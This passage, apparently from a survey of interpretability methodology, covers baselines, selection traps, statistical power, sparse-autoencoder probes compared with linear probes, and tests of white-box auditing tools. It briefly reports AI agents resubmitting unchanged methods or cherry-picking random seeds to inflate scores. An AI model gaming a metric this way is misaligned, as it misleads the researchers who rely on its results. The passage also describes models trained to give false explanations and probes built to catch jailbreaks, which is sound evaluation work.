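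A measured ceiling can also change with the conditions of the run. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) uses a pipeline's fault-free score as the ceiling for its recovery after a fault. For one model, changing how the pipeline ran shifted this ceiling by up to 39 of 120 items. The study therefore also reports ratios that use a ceiling measured under the same conditions as the score being judged.

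When the ceiling is uncertain, the raw uplift is the safest figure to report. If the tool helped, the normalised gain calculated with a perfect score as the ceiling is also a useful minimum, because any lower ceiling would make it larger.

### The selection trap

Researchers often try to avoid a ceiling by keeping only the cases the baseline got wrong. This is reasonable as long as they don't also use those wrong answers as the baseline score.

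An evaluator who is right at random half the time will fail about 100 of 200 cases. If researchers keep only those 100 and rerun them with a useless tool, the evaluator will get about 50 right. The tool appears to add 50 percentage points because the evaluator got none of these cases right before. A fresh run without the tool would also have produced about 50 correct verdicts, so comparing against that run would have shown no uplift.

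The distortion is smaller but still present when cases differ in difficulty. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard, and the evaluator has a 90% chance of getting each easy case right and a 10% chance for each hard one. About a tenth of the cases they fail will be easy ones they were unlucky on. If they retry the failed cases without the tool, they will get 18% right.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found a version of this problem in research on whether models can correct their own answers. Earlier studies had used the answer key to decide when a model should stop, so it retried only the questions it got wrong. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Each question has five options, so guessing among the untried options would have raised the score to about 88%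 in the two rounds allowed. When GPT-3.5 had to review all its answers without the key, its score fell to 38.1% after one round.

The usual remedy is to rerun the baseline on the selected cases, but this fails if the evaluator gives the same answer every time. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained a small model to predict what computer programs print. The exam consisted of 889 programs that the model had failed in all four attempts. Under the exam settings, the untrained model got 12 right, and a repeat run gave the same result on every item. After one round of training, four separately trained versions got between 92 and 131 right.

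Schröder then drew a new exam of 2,340 programs without regard to the model's answers. The first round of training raised the average score on this exam only from 8.3% to 8.7%, though two later rounds added 5.0 and 2.9 points. Training changes many of a model's answers, and on an exam made almost entirely of programs the model had already gotten wrong, nearly every change that affects the score is an improvement. With an evaluator this consistent, researchers need either new cases chosen without regard to its answers or a sham tool that changes its answers as much as the real one does.

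Choosing the best of several noisy results also makes a tool look better than it is. Chen and colleagues found some of their AI agents resubmitting unchanged methods to try to get a higher score by chance, and the agents studied by Wen and colleagues tried many random seeds and kept the best. The chosen version of a tool therefore also needs a fresh run on cases that weren't used to choose it.

### How many cases does a 3-point uplift need?

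A fair comparison can still be wrong by chance, so an uplift needs its own confidence interval, not just separate intervals for the two scores. With four fields, Pando's 90% intervals run from 58.5% to 63.1% with the tool and from 55.1% to 59.3% without it. The overlap doesn't settle whether the tool helped, because both groups of agents predicted the same models, some of which were harder for everyone.

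Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the scores case by case, which removes the difficulty that the two conditions share. If *d* is the score with the tool minus the score without it on a single case, and there are *n* independent cases, then

95% interval for the uplift = mean of d ± 1.96 × √(variance of d / n)

For right-or-wrong verdicts, *d* is 1 when only the evaluator with the tool is right, −1 when only the evaluator without it is right, and 0 otherwise. The cases where the two disagree determine the interval's width.

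Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 3 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. They expect only the tool condition to be right on 9% of cases and only the baseline on 6%. The variance of *d* is 0.09 + 0.06 − 0.03², or about 0.149, and Miller's formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.149 / 0.03² ≈ 1,300 cases

If the two conditions used different cases and scored 78% and 75%, each would need about 3,100 cases to detect the difference reliably. A paired study with only 100 cases and the same overall rate of disagreement between conditions could reliably detect an uplift of about 10 points, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be only weak evidence against a 3-point gain. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation and allows for cases that are hard in both conditions.

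When new cases are scarce, repeated runs make smaller differences detectable. In Miller's 198-question example, taking ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But the calculation should group repeats rather than count them as extra cases, because sixteen audits of the same model share whatever makes that model easy or hard to audit. Questions about the same passage also share difficulty, and Miller found that grouping them tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

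Grouping related test items can change whether a gain is statistically significant. In Schröder's third round of training, all four versions improved significantly on the original exam when the analysis treated each program as independent. But the programs came from only 25 templates, and when the analysis grouped them by template, the 95% interval excluded zero for only one version.

### Reporting by difficulty

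A tool's average uplift depends on the mix of cases. Across Pando's four levels, relevance patching added 4.7 points on average, but someone whose cases resemble the easiest level should expect about 2, and someone whose cases resemble the middle levels should expect more than 6. Reporting results for each level lets readers estimate the gain for their own cases.

An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which the AI advisers work through their disagreement together. For one pair of advisers, with the weakest judge, the collaborative method did 6.3% better than debate, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These differences average to nearly zero, so a reader who saw only the average might conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

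Pando's difficulty levels come from how its researchers built the rules. Where no such measure exists, other researchers can run the no-tool baseline several times on each case and sort the cases by how often it succeeds, say less than 20% of the time, 20% to 80%, and more than 80%. They then need a fresh baseline run to compare with the tool in each band, because reusing the runs that sorted the cases would bring back the selection trap. Sorting judges by their first answer creates the same problem. Judges who start out wrong can only improve and those who start out right can only get worse, so each group needs a comparison group that answers twice without the tool.

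Splitting the results into bands also creates more chances for a false positive. If a tool has no effect, the chance that at least one of five independent bands shows a significant difference at the 5% level is about 23%. Researchers should fix the bands in advance and correct for the number of comparisons. Each band also needs enough cases of its own, so a study may need several thousand cases to detect a 3-point uplift in every band.

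## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-documented case of an interpretability tool whose gains shrank as researchers improved the baselines. Researchers had good reason to expect those gains. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation vector, often several thousand, so it can pick up any accidental pattern that separates its training examples. An SAE probe uses features that are each supposed to represent one concept, such as danger or violence. A probe limited to a few of these features should rely on the relevant concepts and keep working on unfamiliar cases.

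An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = f(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, z lists how active each feature is, and f sets most of those values to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping few features active. An SAE probe is a linear probe on a few entries of z. Because x̂ never matches x exactly, z loses some of the information in x. SAE probes can beat simpler methods only if the benefit of choosing from better concepts outweighs that loss.

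### Harmful intent under unseen jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. To some harmful prompts they added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. They also disguised some harmless prompts as harmful ones, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous-sounding text contained. The final test used prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

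The plain linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The SAEs' training data had not included the model's own chat replies, so the researchers trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

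The autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ loses some of the information in x, which explains part of the result. A linear probe trained on x̂ scored 0.002 lower than one trained on x on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

The baseline scored 0.999, so no SAE probe could have meaningfully beaten it, and the test could only show whether SAE probes did worse. An SAE probe that came close while working differently would have encouraged the team, but they did not find one.

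The linear probe also benefited somewhat from the SAEs. In an early version of the experiment, one of the SAE features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions. They removed this and similar formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to rely on them and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

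The team deprioritised fundamental SAE research. Smith and colleagues wrote that this experiment alone would not have justified the change, but that other groups were getting similar results. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling model behaviour, and noted that linear probes looked good enough for monitoring that uses little compute.

### A toolkit with and without SAEs

Harmful intent might have been a bad task for SAEs, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations, including logistic regression (the standard linear probe), boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features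 whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

The main comparison imitates a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that looks best. The researchers trained the ordinary classifiers, picked the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and scored it on separate test data. Then they repeated the process with SAE probes among the options:

value of SAE probes = test AUROC when SAE probes are available − test AUROC when they are not

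This measures only gains that a practitioner could obtain. An SAE probe that scored worse in validation adds nothing, even if it would have scored better on the test data. One that scored better in validation but worse on the test data counts against SAEs.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had not expected SAEs to help much under such easy conditions, so they created four harder ones.

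| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better on average than logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Eight tasks with translated, altered or harder test examples | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

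When labels were wrong or inputs had changed, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the other two conditions, the procedure chose SAE probes for as many as 40 tasks, so practitioners would have used them often and gained nothing on average. The core results also held on another model, Llama 3.1 8B.

One of the failures shows that a feature can be narrower than its label. A feature for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

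The comparison may be unfair to SAEs because every probe used activations from layer 20, which the researchers picked because the ordinary methods did best there. A model might represent a concept with a few features at one layer and hundreds at another. A linear probe can combine scattered evidence, but an SAE probe limited to 16 features will miss most of it. A fairer toolkit would include every method at several layers and use validation data to choose among them. That could help SAEs, though it would also give the ordinary probes more chances to do well.

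### How the early gains shrank

Two of the researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, were more optimistic when they first described the project in a post titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, which covered more than 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the best of five ordinary methods in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the training labels wrong, they won on more than 40% of datasets. The post now opens with a notice that the newer results are "substantially more negative".

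Part of the change came from asking whether anyone would gain by using SAE probes, which a win rate alone doesn't measure. With very little data, SAE probes had their biggest wins and their biggest losses, so a practitioner who can't tell beforehand which tasks will be wins would get both.

Better baselines account for much of the rest. Researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset about biological misuse. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni's team applied Anthropic's method to 60 datasets, the SAE win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

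But the SAE probes could now use the whole prompt, while the ordinary probes still saw only its last token. The Anthropic researchers had tried to avoid this imbalance by also taking the highest value of each number in the raw activations. That treats both methods the same way but produces a weak baseline, because a single activation number rarely means anything by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues built a probe better suited to raw activations:

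score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), where a = softmax(x₁ · q, x₂ · q, …)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The learned vector q determines the weight aₜ that each token gets, the softmax makes the weights add up to 1, and the learned vector v scores each token for the property. Once the ordinary methods included this attention-based probe, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. About three-fifths of the win rate's earlier rise from 2.2% to 19.6% had therefore come from using a weaker baseline without the probe.

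Simpler methods also reproduced the team's most promising examples of SAEs exposing flaws in datasets. One SAE feature separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. When the researchers ran their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

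Another feature seemed to detect bad grammar in CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of the sentences it flagged were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also flagged mislabelled sentences.

Across all the sentences, the SAE feature and logistic regression agreed with the vote about equally often. The feature was considerably more accurate on sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, so it must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones. Its apparent advantage is another selection effect. The original labels are by definition wrong on every sentence where the vote contradicts them, so a classifier that has learned to imitate the labels will do badly on those sentences.

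### Can SAEs steer a model?

Researchers can also use SAEs to change what a model does, which is called steering. The decoder assigns each feature a direction, and shifting the model's activations in that direction can make the model talk about, say, the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering tests whether a feature has the effect its label suggests.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other ways of steering two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels of existing SAE features. For each concept, they generated 72 texts that expressed it and 72 that did not, which the other methods could learn from. The SAEs used features that already had labels. A language model then rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

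score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for making a model produce incoherent text about the target concept.

Prompting worked best, followed by finetuning, which means training the model further. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means, one of the simplest methods that uses activations:

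w = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts without it

Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of w to its activations, and detect a concept by taking the dot product of w with the activations. The detection test included hard cases in which a related word appeared in a different sense. Difference-in-means was among the best methods on this test, and SAEs again did worse.

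Some of the SAEs' poor steering may have come from bad labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They dropped features with little effect on the model's output and tuned the steering strength for each remaining one. With these changes, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes less compute, but still worse than prompting.

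The SAEs in this comparison may have had easier concepts, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts. Their method also needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary, and anyone with such data can use difference-in-means instead.

Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to find out how well SAE features capture concepts. It doesn't apply if the aim is just to get a model to mention baseball, because a user can ask it to.

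### Comparing SAEs with random ones

SAEs also do well on tests designed for them, but so do some random baselines. As described earlier, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs often get similar scores on trained models and on models with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE.

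Each of the three random SAEs has one restricted part, and the rest trains normally. The frozen decoder gives every feature a random direction that never changes. The frozen encoder randomly sets what activates each feature, and this also never changes. The soft-frozen decoder lets directions change during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

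The table shows scores for one common type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality. The detection columns show how accurately a probe identifies a concept from one or five features; guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces feature values for one city with those for another. A good edit might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while leaving its answer for the language spoken there as French.

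| Version | Explained variance | Detection, one feature | Detection, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

When each probe uses one feature, the trained SAE scores 0.72 on detection and the random control, an SAE with a frozen decoder, scores 0.69. The control achieves 87% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing, which makes the score of 0.72 much less impressive.

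Korznikov and colleagues go further and conclude that their random baselines match trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for detection and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single random baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. Across the layers and models they tried, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 detection comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

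The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to a random starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has almost no chance of lining up closely with a given concept. But it can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with one, which may be enough to do well on these tests.

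The choice of random version also matters when comparing how readable the features are. One language model described what activates a feature, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen version. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 70%.

The researchers also trained SAEs on artificial data built from known features, to check whether SAEs find the right ones. The abstract of the February preprint reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance, and concludes that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, reports that three of four types of SAE recovered 7% to 9%, and concludes only that current tests can't certify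 that an SAE has learned meaningful features. A November revision of the preprint keeps the broader claim in its abstract, but its conclusion calls the findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs".

The ICML conclusion is better supported. The fourth type, TopK, recovered far more features than the others, though on real activations its random versions were competitive with the trained one. The artificial data also assumed that features occur independently, which real concepts do not. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides larger artificial datasets with correlated and hierarchical features. Even so, the experiment shows why a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Many different sets of directions can add up to the same activation vector, just as 7 + 3 and 6 + 4 both equal 10.

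### Detection and discovery

SAEs learn without labels, so supporters can object that most of these tests measured the wrong thing. Each detection task started with a concept people had chosen and examples they had labelled, which is what a linear probe needs. The concept as the model represents it might also differ slightly from the labelled one. An SAE that captured the model's version of harmful intent could score below a probe on a benchmark and still be more useful for understanding the model.

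Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, responded to the DeepMind results by arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on unfamiliar cases when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, and this could be false however good the SAE is. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a probe may use.

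Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model to rank eight features by their relevance to a task and then removing the lowest-ranked ones. On two of three tasks, this raised the AUROC on changed inputs by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the SAE probes had lost when the inputs changed.

Smith and colleagues argue that the failure matters whatever its cause. People need to detect harmful intent, so a tool that misses it is less useful in practice, even if it represents the model's own concepts faithfully.

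In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on a task closer to discovery, which was to describe how two language models differ without deciding in advance what to look for. They collected both models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts. The SAE method passed the replies through a third model, found features that were active more often in one model's replies, and turned them into written descriptions. The baseline asked a language model to list the differences between each pair of replies, grouped similar differences and summarised each group.

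A language model then checked every description against replies to 500 new prompts:

frequency = prompts where the behaviour distinguishes the replies / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the description names the right model / prompts where the behaviour distinguishes the replies

For example, a description saying that one model gave harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. The behaviour was rare, but whenever it distinguished the replies, the description was right about which model showed it.

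Across three pairs of models, the SAE method and the baseline had similar accuracy and frequency, and other language models rated their descriptions about equally interesting. The baseline's descriptions were usually more general. For example, it reported that a newer version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the baseline detected that training a model on risky financial advice had cut its average reply from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method was better at small details and explicitly identified an increase in mathematical notation.

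Neither method detected that one model had been trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption almost never showed in the model's replies. The study ran the SAE only on the replies, not on the activations of the models being compared. Kempf and colleagues think access to those activations could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

### Is inspectability worth the lost accuracy?

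Some researchers choose SAEs even though they are less accurate. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), who work at the bank Barclays, built probes to predict whether an AI agent's next step required an external tool, such as a data lookup. On Gemma 3 27B, an SAE probe was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 51% for always giving the more common answer. Probes on raw activations did better than SAE probes on both models in the study. On a second benchmark, neither kind was consistently better.

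Tatsat and Shater kept the SAE probes because someone reviewing a warning needs to know what caused it. A raw probe gives only a score, while an SAE probe also gives a list of named features.

The usefulness of that list depends on the feature labels. For a second probe, which rated how risky a tool call was, the top features on Gemma had labels such as "usernames, passwords, authentication", which a reviewer could use. The top features for whether a tool was needed had labels such as "punctuation, numbers, list sequences", which explain very little. Labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature labelled as detecting the names of researchers and scientific authors identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989.

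A short list of features may also leave out most of the reasons for a warning. When Tatsat and Shater removed the ten most important features from the tool-need probe on another model, GPT-OSS 20B, four of ten test decisions changed. On Gemma, removing 200 features changed only one of ten. A reviewer who read the top five Gemma features would learn little about why the probe made its decision.

The SAE probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. The risk probe classified 88.5% of Gemma's tool calls correctly, but labeling every call low-risk would have scored 86.7%, because most calls were low-risk. The probe did catch 61 of the 89 high-risk calls, while that rule would have caught none.

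Tatsat and Shater rate the SAE monitor as more useful for audits than the raw probe, but this is their judgement, not a measured uplift. Researchers could measure the uplift by asking reviewers to diagnose failures with the feature list, without it, and with a list from another case.

There is better evidence that SAEs make exploration easier. Smith and colleagues are not sure they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had inspected the data by hand. Kantamneni and colleagues note that websites already provide descriptions of many SAE features. They also suggest that SAEs can separate several patterns in a dataset, while a linear probe shows only the strongest combined one. These advantages could save an investigator time even when a simpler method would eventually find the same thing, but none of these studies measured how much time.

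### Two lessons from good baselines

According to Marks, when a simple baseline matches an SAE on a task, people should conclude that the task was less impressive than they had believed, so success on it is weaker evidence that SAEs are useful. They should also conclude that tasks where interpretability beats other methods are rarer than they thought, which makes interpretability as a whole less important.

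*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* gives the reasoning behind the first lesson. It argues that researchers can validate an insight by using it to solve a problem that nobody else can solve. If a simple method also solves the problem, solving it no longer validates the insight.

How much each lesson applies depends on the baseline. In an auditing exercise that Marks worked on, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. The search never looks inside the model, so he takes the result almost entirely as evidence that interpretability is needed less often. By contrast, researchers rediscovered the full stops in ChatGPT's writing by examining what a linear probe responded to, which Marks considers arguably a form of interpretability. That result mostly shifts credit from SAEs to a simpler interpretability method.

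Marks does not count a linear probe as interpretability when researchers use it only to classify. By that standard, DeepMind's result on harmful intent is evidence against the need for interpretability in general, not just against SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, DeepMind's team now recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting and probing, and adding complexity only once they have failed.

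*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that standard machine learning is the better choice for problems people can readily detect from a model's behaviour. Marks expects most of interpretability's value to come from cases where nobody can collect data that isolates the problem. For example, a model might say what it believes, or it might say what it thinks the user believes. If the two always agree in the available data, no labelled examples can separate them, so a linear probe can't learn to tell them apart.

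Marks and his colleagues had already tried a small version of this. They deleted the SAE features that seemed related to gender, which removed a classifier's reliance on gender without using any gender labels. Later work found that simply deleting gendered words from the text also did well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is now less confident that the SAE method will work on harder ones, but he still thinks it could solve problems that almost no other technique can.

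Another participant in the discussion doubted that such problems would come up in practice, since a team willing to put that much effort into interpretability could create the missing data instead. If teams can usually do that, a linear probe will remain hard to beat.

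## Do tools that read a model's internals reveal more than its inputs and answers?

Linear probes usually do better than sparse autoencoders, but both read a model's activations, so this result doesn't settle whether looking inside a model is worthwhile. To settle that, researchers have to compare white-box tools with an evaluator who can only question the model and read its answers.

### The elicitation confounder

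Suppose a bank's model turns down loan applicants because of their postcodes. An auditor runs an interpretability tool that highlights the postcode, and uses this to explain the model's decisions correctly. If the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model for its reasons, the tool uncovered nothing hidden and was just another way to get the same information.

Zhong and colleagues warn that investigators can often get hidden information directly out of the models in AuditBench, which makes it hard to isolate what the white-box tools add. An ordinary no-tool baseline doesn't remove this elicitation confounder if its evaluator never asks the model to explain itself.

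### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove how much a white-box tool could add for an evaluator who has already questioned the model. Let D be the questions and the model's answers, V the model's explanation of itself and W the tool's output. The evaluator must predict the model's yes-or-no answer Y to a new input X. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

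0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

In words, the gain in accuracy is at most the square root of half the conditional mutual information between the tool's output and the answer. Everything after the vertical bar is what the evaluator has without the tool, so repeating that information doesn't count toward the bound. If the model's explanation states its whole rule correctly, then D, V and X already determine the answer, so the conditional mutual information is zero and even a perfectly accurate tool can't improve the evaluator's accuracy.

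If the tool supplies 0.02 nats of new information, accuracy can rise by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. An evaluator could gain almost exactly that much. Suppose yes and no look equally likely for every input, and the tool's output shifts the odds to 60:40 one way or the other. The output then supplies about 0.02 nats, and choosing the more likely answer raises accuracy from 50% to 60%.

A similar amount of information can also leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose the evaluator is 70% sure of "yes" in every case, and the tool's output changes this to 80% in half the cases and 60% in the rest. That is slightly more information, 0.024 nats, but the best prediction is still "yes" every time, so accuracy stays at 70%.

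The proof uses the fact that the best predictor always picks the likelier answer. A tool can't raise that predictor's accuracy by more than the average amount it shifts the probability of "yes", and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits that shift. The resulting limit is half the one Anwar and colleagues proved for monitors, which allowed a gain of 20 percentage points from 0.02 nats of information.

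A real predictor can gain more than the limit because it may miss something in the model's answers that an ideal predictor would notice. The tool's output may make up for this without containing any new information.

### Pando

To control what questioning could reveal, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. The decisions were whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film and whether a request violated a policy. Each rule was a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of a case's ten labelled fields. They trained the rules into the models' weights because an evaluator or tool could have copied a rule written in the prompt.

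A third of the models learned only to answer yes or no. Another third learned to add a truthful reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". The rest learned to give reasons based on a false rule that shared no fields with the real one. To get a reason from a model, the researchers prefilled its answer with the decision and the word "because" and let it write ten more tokens.

Every agent saw the same ten decisions, and most also got either the model's stated reasons or the output of one interpretability tool. GPT-5.1 then wrote a hypothesis about the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that hypothesis to the other 90 inputs.

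The table shows the accuracy of these predictions. The columns give the kind of explanation the target models had learned to provide.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | None | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
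| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking models for explanations worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the explanations were truthful. When the explanations were false, agents that read them did worse than agents with no extra evidence, while relevance patching still helped. The logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely next words, did not reliably help. Neither did circuit tracing, which maps how features inside the model lead to its answer.

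When the agents saw only three decisions, relevance patching added about 10 points for models that gave no reasons or false ones. This gain shrank as the agents saw more decisions, so ordinary questioning could replace part of what the tool provided.

The no-tool agents could also have made better use of the ten decisions. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded any that contradicted the ten decisions and let the rest vote on each new case. The program used nothing from inside the target model, yet it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. Relevance patching beat the program by 2.6, 3.1 and 0.2 points, and the no-tool agents by 4.7, 6.4 and 3.7 points. The program had an advantage because it was built around decision trees, and nobody told the agents that the rules took that form. Still, some of the tool's measured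 uplift probably came from making up for the agents' weak reasoning about the decisions.

No agent in the main comparison received both the model's stated reasons and a tool's output, so the comparison doesn't show whether relevance patching would add anything to a truthful explanation.

### Why gradients worked

A gradient measures how strongly an output responds to a small change in an input. The plain gradient method scores each field by how much its words affect the model's preference for "yes" over "no":

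field score = Σₜ ‖∂(yes − no) / ∂eₜ‖

Here "yes" and "no" are the model's raw scores for the two answers, eₜ is the vector representing token t, and the sum covers the tokens in the field. Relevance patching changes how the model's layers pass these influences backwards, which gives better estimates.

One model, for example, answered yes for used cars and no for new ones. For a used BMW, relevance patching scored the car's condition highest, at 7.85, followed by its price, at 6.82. SAE features for the same car had descriptions such as "car brands and models" and "describing condition". These descriptions were accurate, but they would have been just as accurate if the model's answer had not depended on the car's condition.

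The same difference appeared across 80 car models. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, on top of what the field's name and value explained. It explained 19% for plain gradients and at most 2.3% for the logit lens and several SAE methods. Gradients measured how the model used a field, while the other methods mostly showed which fields were present.

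The signal from gradients was lost when the researchers used them to rank SAE features. Membership in the rule explained only 0.1% of the variation, because the descriptions of the top features hardly ever mentioned the fields.

Relevance patching helped agents identify the right fields much more than it helped them predict decisions. For models that gave no reasons, it raised F1 by 16.8 points, from 61.6% to 78.4%, but accuracy by only 4.7 points. As with the four-field rules, the thresholds were the hard part. The tree-voting program's F1 was only 68.0%, so the tool seems to have supplied information about the fields that was hard to get from the decisions.

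An auditor who could choose the inputs might not need the tool even for this. Zhong and colleagues found which fields mattered by changing each field's value 10,000 times and checking whether the answer changed, which requires only black-box access. An auditor could do the same on a smaller scale. The agents couldn't, because their ten inputs were chosen at random, so the result applies to auditors who can try only a few inputs or can't choose them.

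One experiment makes it less likely that the other tools failed because they were used poorly. The researchers had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying 78 designs for a better agent. It tried SAE features, attention weights and other signals, but found nothing that added much to gradients. The final design beat relevance patching by only one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

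### Do verbalisers read the model or the text?

A further problem with activation verbalisers is that they are themselves language models with extensive knowledge of the world. Li and colleagues, who gave the example of Alice and her country, tested two types of verbaliser. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model with no special training and prompts the model to describe it. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) first trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations.

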